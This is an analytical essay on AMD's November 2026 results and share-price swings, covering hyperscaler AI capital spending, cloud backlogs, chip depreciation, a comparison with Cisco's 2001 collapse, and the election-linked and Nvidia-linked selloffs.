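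Google has begun selling complete systems built around its TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself, and these were "a meaningful contributor" to its growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Selling a machine brings in money once, while renting it out brings in money every month, so growth from system sales may be harder to repeat. Those sales also compete directly with AMD's.

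Customers have signed contracts for much more. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in services ordered but not yet delivered, according to a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion. Together, the two backlogs equal almost four years of the two cloud businesses' revenue at the third quarter's pace.

A backlog becomes revenue only if the customers can pay, and some of those customers have close ties to the seller. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Amazon and Alphabet both own shares in Anthropic. But plenty of demand comes from established companies. 鲍 reports that Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models.

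Amazon's results allow a rough estimate of the return on this spending. AWS's quarterly operating income rose by $6.4 billion over the year, or almost $26 billion at an annual rate. Amazon's capital spending in 2025 was $128 billion. If that spending produced all of the extra profit, it earned about 20% a year before tax, which is a good return. The true return could be higher, because Amazon spent some of the money on warehouses and other things outside AWS, or lower, because some of the growth would have happened anyway.

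The same calculation gives a lower return for 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% would add about $74 billion to AWS's annual revenue of $184 billion, and about $28 billion to its profit at the current margin. That would be a return of about 13% on the $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. So even if Jassy's forecast comes true, each dollar spent in 2026 would earn much less than one spent in 2025, unless margins rise or much of the 2026 spending pays off later. The spending would still be profitable, but a shortfall in growth would be harder to absorb.

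### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from the cloud companies, so part of the cloud companies' revenue depends on how much OpenAI and Anthropic earn. OpenAI said its annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that its annualized revenue had reached $14 billion. Both were growing so fast that these figures almost certainly understate their revenue in late 2026.

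They were also losing money. Microsoft, which owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, reported that its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its own profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That implies OpenAI lost roughly $10 billion in three months, about as much as a gigawatt of AMD's accelerators would cost at the lowest reported price.

A company with losses on this scale depends on investors. If investors stopped funding AI developers, cloud companies would lose some of their biggest customers and part of their backlog, and AMD would lose orders from both the developers and the cloud companies that serve them. The hyperscalers' strong profits protect AMD less than they seem to, because its largest announced deals include those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

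### How long the chips last

The yearly charge for a chip's cost, called depreciation, depends on how long the company expects to use the chip. In 2025 the hyperscalers mostly assumed that servers would last five to six years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic, because Nvidia releases better chips so often.

A cloud company that buys $100 billion of chips needs $33.3 billion of revenue a year to recover the purchase price alone if the chips last three years, but only $16.7 billion if they last six. It also has to earn a return for its investors and pay for power, buildings and staff. The table adds these in turn, assuming a return of 8% a year and running costs of $15 billion a year.

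| Yearly revenue needed to cover | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| The price of the chips | $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| The price and an 8% return | $38.8 billion | $21.6 billion |
| The price, the return and running costs | $53.8 billion | $36.6 billion |

The second row uses the formula for repaying a loan in equal yearly amounts. Each year's amount is the price times r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the return and n is the number of years. Once running costs are included, halving the chips' life raises the revenue needed by about half instead of doubling it.

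Chips can also keep working but earn less each year. When a new accelerator makes each token cheaper, customers will pay less to rent an old one. If rental income fell by 30% a year, $100 billion of chips that lasted six years would have to bring in $34 billion in their first year to recover their price, about the same as chips that earned a steady income but lasted only three years. Whenever AMD launches a much better accelerator, it reduces what its own customers can earn from their older chips.

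Old chips were probably still bringing in good revenue in late 2026, because computing power was scarce. Jassy said of AWS's new capacity that "customers are gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installs it. That scarcity may not last, because the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on more capacity.

Recent spending also reduces profits only slightly at first, because depreciation starts only when a company puts its chips to use. If a company bought and began using $100 billion of chips evenly over a year, and depreciated them over six years, it would record about $8 billion of depreciation that year and about $17 billion the next. Lair (2026) writes in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that most of the hyperscalers' spending has yet to be deducted from their profits.

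The investment analyst Thomas Monteiro told Wheatley that AI spending had previously hurt only Alphabet's cash flow but was now reducing its profits as well. There is little evidence for this so far. Alphabet's operating income fell from $40.8 billion in the second quarter to $40.6 billion in the third, but it was still 30% higher than a year earlier. Rijo reports a $1.0 billion charge for European fines, which could account for the whole dip. Monteiro's warning about the coming years is better supported, since depreciation is bound to rise after spending has nearly doubled.

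### Plans for 2027

None of these companies announced a cut to 2027 capital spending in their October results. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion, up from about $200 billion in 2026. Amazon expects a significant increase from $220 billion. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company would "continue investing aggressively". Several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

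These plans leave plenty of room for AMD's target. Alphabet's increase alone would be about $100 billion, while AMD needs at least $42 billion of extra revenue from all its customers combined. But much of Alphabet's money will go to its own TPUs, and plans can change quickly. Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion between February and July, and it could lower the next one just as fast.

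Alphabet will probably have to raise more money to carry out its plan. Its operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter, or about $170 billion a year. If that grew by 25%, in line with its recent revenue growth, it would reach about $210 billion in 2027, about $90 billion less than the plan requires. Alphabet raised twice that over the past year, so it can probably raise the money, but its spending now depends partly on what lenders and shareholders think of AI.

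*Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reported in July that the hyperscalers were starting to show returns on AI, but that the cost was reducing their free cash flow. Both trends continued in the October results. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off, according to Stanciuc.

### Cisco in 2000

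AMD's forecast does not prove that demand will last, because a supplier can fail to see trouble coming. Cisco, the leading maker of the equipment that directs internet traffic, failed to see it in November 2000. It reported quarterly revenue of $6.5 billion, 66% more than a year earlier, and its chief executive, John Chambers, predicted growth of at least 50% for the full fiscal year.

Cisco's revenue rose again in the next quarter, to $6.75 billion, though its profit narrowly missed analysts' forecasts. Orders then collapsed, and in the quarter that ended in April 2001 revenue fell to $4.73 billion, 30% less than in the previous quarter. Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory and lost $2.7 billion. Its revenue for the full year still grew by 18%.

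If the same thing happened to AMD after a $17 billion quarter, its revenue would fall to about $12 billion. A write-off equal to a third of a quarter's revenue, as at Cisco, would cost AMD $5.7 billion, or about half of its current inventory.

Cisco had built up inventory because parts were scarce and its customers seemed to want more than it could deliver. Some of them had ordered the same equipment from several suppliers and canceled what they no longer needed. AMD is also building up inventory during a shortage. Its inventory equals 86% of its third-quarter revenue, while Cisco's was less than 40% of a quarter's revenue shortly before the collapse. The two ratios aren't fully comparable because AMD's products take longer to make.

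Many of Cisco's customers were young telecom and internet companies that had never made a profit, and they stopped ordering when investors stopped funding them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, could pay for large data centers out of their own income. Microsoft alone earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Cisco's customers, although their revenue is much larger.

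Telecom companies had also laid far more cable than they could use, whereas cloud companies in 2026 were renting out new capacity almost as soon as they installed it. That makes an immediate glut unlikely, but one could still come in 2027 or 2028, when far more capacity is due to open. Unused chips would lose value faster than unused cable, which later owners could still use years afterwards.

One case can't show how often this happens, and most companies that give strong forecasts meet them. But Chambers was right that internet use would keep growing. Traffic grew throughout the slump, yet Cisco's annual revenue didn't pass its 2001 level until 2005.

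## Whether investors' fears eased in the weeks that followed

AMD's shares rose more than 7% on the evening of 3 November but lost about six-sevenths of that gain by the next day's close. They fell 17% the day after that. A week later they were well above their price before the results, but by late November they had fallen well below it.

| Date | AMD close | AMD, change on the day | PHLX index, change | Nasdaq Composite close | Main news |
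|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | $483.90 | +3.7% | – | about 25,380 | AMD's results, after the close; US midterm elections |
| 4 November | $488.78 | +1.0% | – | 25,737 | Democrats win Congress |
| 5 November | $404.40 | −17.3% | −12.25% | 24,315 | Fear of limits on data centers |
| 10 November | $515.21 | – | – | – | Investigation at Nvidia |
| 11 November | $552.90 | +7.3% | – | – | Investigation at Nvidia |
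| 12 November | about $585 | about +5.9% | +10.6% over four days | – | Nvidia's chief executive resigns |
| 13 November | $535.83 | −8.4% | −3.6% shortly before the close | 25,136 | Doubts about Nvidia's role as a financier |
| 19 November | $489.19 | −7.7% | – | 23,879 | Short seller's report; Anthropic's stock market debut |
| 20 November | about $424 | −13.3% | −10.7% | 22,618 | Second sell-off |
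| 27 November | $418.68 | +3.1% | – | 24,130 | General rise in technology shares |
| 1 December | – | +8.4% | – | 24,800 | Waymo chooses AMD's embedded chips |
| 2 December | – | – | – | 24,689 | Chip shares fall |

The prices for 4 and 5 November come from *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%* (Lincoln, 2026), and those for 10 and 11 November come from *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Jumps 7.3%* (Garza, 2026). Both are brief notes on a stock website, but the Associated Press reported the same 17.3% fall. Figures marked "about" are calculated from a neighboring day's close and the reported percentage change.

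### The evening of 3 November and the next day

AMD published its results after the New York market had closed. Investors can still trade in the evening, but volume is usually a small fraction of the roughly 32 million AMD shares traded in an average session. A buyer then quickly uses up the shares on offer near the last price and has to pay more for the rest, so a modest order can move the price by several percent.

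The evening price has an advantage over later ones because the result of that day's U.S. midterm elections had almost no effect on it. Most states were still voting when MarketWatch reported AMD's 7% gain.

On 4 November the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in the headline of *KI-Boom heizt AMD-Wachstum weiter an* (2026) that the shares were falling. They recovered by the close and ended $4.88 higher than the day before. A 7% gain would have been about $34, so roughly one-seventh of that gain remained. The close was still a dollar below the $489.82 that Moadel's *AMD Advances 5%, Intel Rises 4%, Marvell Gains 2%* (2026) gave as AMD's price on the morning of 3 November. People who bought that morning in the hope of a good report had made no money a day later, although the report was good.

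It would be too quick to conclude that the forecast had no effect. Economists who study such reactions subtract the return that a share would probably have had without the news. What is left over is called the abnormal return, and it depends on the comparison:

- The Nasdaq rose 1.4% on 4 November. Measured against it, AMD's abnormal return was −0.4 percentage points.
- Nvidia fell 3.2%. Measured against Nvidia, AMD's abnormal return was +4.2 points.

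Nvidia is probably a better comparison for AMD than the Nasdaq, because the election result affected both companies in similar ways but helped many of the index's other members. Nvidia's shares had risen about 2% on the evening AMD reported, which suggests that AMD's good news did not hurt Nvidia. The forecast may therefore have added around four points to AMD's price, and politics may have then erased most of that gain.

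That result is weak, though, because four points was not far from an ordinary daily move for AMD's shares in this period. By 19 November they had fallen 7% or more in five of the previous 15 sessions, according to *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling* (Phillips, 2026).

### The sell-off of 5 November

On 5 November the PHLX Semiconductor Index fell to 9,011.14 in its biggest one-day percentage loss since March 2020, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). AMD and the memory maker Micron both fell further than the index, with Micron losing 17.5%. Nvidia lost 9.3% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). This left AMD's shares 16% below their price before its results, although none of these reports mentions bad news about its orders.

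Most reports blamed the elections. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and investors wondered whether newly elected officials would limit the building of data centers, which would reduce orders for AI chips. Agence France-Presse reported that some of the winners had proposed pausing new projects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026).

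Troise and Veiga (2026) report in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the winners who wanted a slowdown held both federal and state offices. The coverage is vague about who they were and what they proposed. EconoTimes' summary of AFP's report names no official or bill. The Associated Press comes closest to an example by linking its sentence about forced pauses to its story on the Texas governor's race between Greg Abbott and Gina Hinojosa. Investors seem to have been reacting to the general possibility of a slowdown rather than to any particular law.

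How soon that could happen depends on the office. Congress could pass a national moratorium, but the new members would not take their seats until January, and President Trump could veto it. In August he had warned towns against fighting data centers, according to the title of a report that Moadel links to. States and local governments can act sooner because they grant many of the permits and regulate power companies. If one state paused construction, builders could still go to another, so a pause would probably delay construction and raise its cost rather than stop it.

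Neither kind of restriction threatened AMD's fourth-quarter forecast much, because machines due for delivery by December go mostly to sites that already exist or are nearly finished. The political explanation therefore makes sense only if investors were worried about later years. That is plausible, since much of AMD's high share price depended on distant profits.

### Other explanations for the fall

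A purely political explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Investors knew on Wednesday, 4 November, that Republicans had lost Congress, and that day the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had its best day in three months. Nvidia's fall suggests that some people were already selling AI shares because of the election. But the rout came a day later and built up slowly. The Nasdaq was down 1.1% on Thursday morning (Associated Press, *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady*, 2026) and 5.2% by early afternoon (Associated Press, *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). The loss grew without fresh news, probably because falling prices frightened more people into selling.

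AFP also reported that opposition to data centers crosses party lines. If so, a Republican victory would not have removed the risk, and the election should have changed investors' expectations less than the size of the fall suggests.

The 9.8% fall in CoreWeave's shares fits a general retreat from AI at least as well as it fits a specific fear of moratoriums on new building. The company rents out access to AI chips, so if governments stopped new building, its existing capacity would become scarcer and could earn higher rents. But CoreWeave also needs new sites to grow, so its share price is only a rough way to distinguish between the two explanations.

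Borrowing costs do not explain the day's fall, although they had been a major worry in October and the Associated Press listed them again. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which strongly influences the interest companies pay, dropped from 4.90% to 4.84%, and it had been above 5.30% in October. AFP also mentioned recovering oil prices. Brent crude rose 3.9%, but expensive oil hurts most businesses, so it does not explain why the chip index fell nearly three times as far as the S&P 500.

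Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss bank Swissquote, probably gave the best short explanation. In a commentary that the Associated Press quoted, she said the Democratic victory could hinder AI investment, which was "already facing questions over massive spending, future returns and financing". On this view, the election was a trigger, and it did so much damage because many investors were already nervous. This would also explain why AMD's forecast did so little to protect the shares, since a strong quarter resolves few of those questions.

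### Why a price cannot identify its own cause

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect, how fast they think those profits will grow and the return they demand for taking the risk. A standard formula combines the three:

price = next year's expected profit per share / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors expect AMD to earn $12 a share next year, expect profits to grow by 7.5% a year and require a return of 10%. The formula gives $12 / 0.025, or $480. These numbers are only illustrative, and no company grows at a steady rate forever, but they show how little has to change for the price to fall to $400, a loss of 17%:

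- Investors expect $10 of profit next year instead of $12.
- They expect profits to grow by 7% a year instead of 7.5%.
- They require a return of 10.5% instead of 10%, because AI shares seem riskier.
- They see a one-in-three chance of restrictions that would cut AMD's value in half.

Investors have become more pessimistic about AMD's orders for the coming year only in the first case. In the third, they can still believe every forecast AMD has made. No one can tell from the price alone which of these happened, and several may have happened at once on 5 November.

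Other prices from the same day can help a little to explain a fall in stocks. A rise in interest rates, for instance, should have raised bond yields, but they fell. No traded price measures the chance of a moratorium on data centers, though, and news reports explain a fall mostly by asking analysts, who often don't know the cause.

### The rebound and Nvidia's chief executive

On the morning of 6 November, AMD's shares were up 8% at $437.11, having recovered nearly two-fifths of the previous day's loss. Micron was also up 8%, and Intel and Nvidia were each up 5%. The political risk had not fallen since the day before. Moadel suggested that buyers might be responding to AMD's strong business, or that sellers might have run out of shares they wanted to sell.

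News about Nvidia then pushed AMD's shares much higher. That weekend investors learned that Nvidia's board was investigating whether one of chief executive Jensen Huang's relationships had compromised business secrets. Huang resigned on 12 November. The PHLX index rose 10.6% in the first four days of that week, according to MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026). Investors reasoned that a weaker Nvidia would leave more business for its rivals and give its suppliers more power over prices.

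AMD closed at about $585 on 12 November, 45% above its close a week earlier and 21% above its price before the results. The rise does not by itself show that AMD had calmed investors' fears about AI spending, because many buyers were betting that AMD would win customers from Nvidia, and that bet could succeed even if AI spending didn't grow. Oppenheimer's upgrade of AMD on 9 November may also have lifted the price.

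The next day AMD's shares lost more than they had gained on the day Huang resigned. MarketWatch reported that investors had begun to think about Nvidia's role in funding the AI industry. In October, for example, Nvidia had pledged money to Meta's share sale. Analysts called Nvidia the "central bank of AI" and thought it might now provide less funding. If it stopped supporting AI companies, some of them might have less to spend on chips, including AMD's.

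24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) instead attributes the sell-off to a change of mood about AI spending rather than news about any one company. MarketWatch's account is more convincing because it explains why AMD did so much worse than the chip index. AMD had gained a lot from Huang's troubles, so it had more gains to lose.

Still, explanations of this kind are easy to find afterwards. Nvidia unexpectedly gave Huang the job back on 23 November, and AI shares rallied in relief, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Chip shares had also risen when his position was in danger.

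### The short seller's report of 19 November

Nvidia was due to publish its results the week after Huang resigned, and 24/7 Wall St. expected them to settle the argument over what the company was worth. The results did not calm investors, and the S&P 500 fell every day that week. The Associated Press's reports on the heavy selling of 19 and 20 November do not mention Nvidia's results.

AMD fell 7.7% on 19 November. Phillips attributes the drop to a critical Hunterbrook Media report on AMD's business in China, small investors selling AMD to buy Anthropic shares on their first day of trading, and a fall in the whole market after a strong start.

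Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had sold AMD short, so it would profit if the shares fell. Hunterbrook argued in a report that AMD was as exposed to American export restrictions as Nvidia. IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker, had been on the US government's export blacklist since March 2025, and Hunterbrook said IEIT had kept publishing updates with newer AMD firmware, the code that lets AMD's chips run in a server. Hunterbrook also put AMD's 2025 sales to customers in mainland China and Hong Kong at $7.75 billion, or 22.4% of revenue. AMD replied that the claims misrepresented its business. Hunterbrook said its records did not, on their own, establish a violation of export law.

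The timing of the fall makes Hunterbrook's report a likely cause. AMD opened 2.3% higher and reached $555.01 in early trading. After Hunterbrook published the report at 10:27 a.m., the shares dropped as low as $470.56, 15% below their high. The S&P 500 also fell, but only by 2%.

None of this was evidence against AMD's forecast, and Anthropic's debut was arguably good news for AMD. The debut was the largest public share offering in history, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. Money from investors makes it easier for Anthropic, a big customer, to pay for the AMD systems it plans to install. But the debut also gave small investors a reason to sell AMD, so AMD's share price can fall even as the outlook for AI spending improves.

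### The second sell-off

The whole industry did worse the next day, when the PHLX index fell 10.7%, AMD 13.3% and Nvidia 13.8%. The S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its October record, and the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% but stayed above their offering price.

This time investors talked openly about the spending itself. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told Troise and Veiga that the belief that AI could "continue to spend unlimited amounts of money" and support the stock market was ending. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners attributed an "AI repricing" to slower data-center building, less funding and slower growth in technology profits, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Inquisitr also cites a CBS News report that investors feared tighter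 limits on chip exports.

Saperstein's description doesn't match the big cloud companies' October plans for 2027, which included no cuts. He may have been right about what would happen next, but that was still a prediction. AMD's shares had fallen to about $424, with no reported change to the fourth-quarter forecast it had issued 17 days earlier.

### The position in early December

AMD's shares fell to their lowest price of the month, $370.40, at some point between 20 and 27 November. By 27 November they had recovered to $418.68, which was 36% below their record of 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026). They were still 13% below their close on 3 November, while the Nasdaq had lost about 5% over the same period.

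On 1 December AMD's shares rose 8.4% after Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, chose AMD's embedded processors for the computers in its cars, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The rise was larger than the one on the evening of the forecast, although embedded chips bring in only about 8% of AMD's revenue. It added more than $50 billion to AMD's market value, which is hard to justify with an order for robotaxi chips. Other AI shares were also recovering that day, and that wider recovery probably explains part of AMD's rise.

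Even after this jump, AMD was probably still below its price before the results. To return to that price, $483.90, on 1 December, the shares would have had to rise more than 6% on 30 November. Several other chip and storage companies rose that much, but Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) does not name AMD among the big gainers.

Chip shares fell again on 2 December. Nvidia lost more than 3% because members of Congress were still unconvinced by Huang's explanations, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said investors were "struggling to price the importance of congressional anger". Borrowing costs were also rising. The ten-year government bond yield was 5.08%, higher than on election night, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve,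 the US central bank, would raise interest rates the following week.

### Fear of weak orders and fear of bad investments

AMD's forecast was mainly evidence about orders, and investors seem to have believed it. None of the reports on November's falls attributes them to weak demand for AMD's chips.

Analysts' estimates are a better guide to whether investors' fears eased than the share price is. After the results, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of AMD's 2027 revenue by about 11%. By 27 November, the shares were 13% cheaper than before the results. If investors shared the bank's estimate and it had not changed since, they expected more revenue in 2027 than before but were paying about 22% less for each dollar of it.

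The forecast may still have eased very little fear, even about orders. Before the results, analysts had already expected fast growth in 2027, so few of them can have thought AMD's customers were about to stop buying. Share prices can't show whether investors were relieved on 3 November or had never worried much about AMD's near-term sales.

Investors still feared at the end of the month that AI spending was unwise. The Associated Press described a long-standing worry that AI won't earn enough to justify the investment, along with concerns about high interest rates and the election results. Strong orders cannot settle the worry about AI's earnings and can even make it worse, because customers who buy more machines will lose more if the machines earn too little.

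Financing is a partial exception. Investors still put a record sum into the AI developer Anthropic through its offering, in the same week that they sold chip shares heavily. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November. This is more direct evidence than AMD's share price of whether one of AMD's customers can pay its bills, but it is weak evidence about companies that depend on loans.

AMD could do less about the fear of restrictions than about investors' other fears. Lisa Su said customers had the land and power they needed for 2027, but she said so on the afternoon of election day, before anyone knew who had won.
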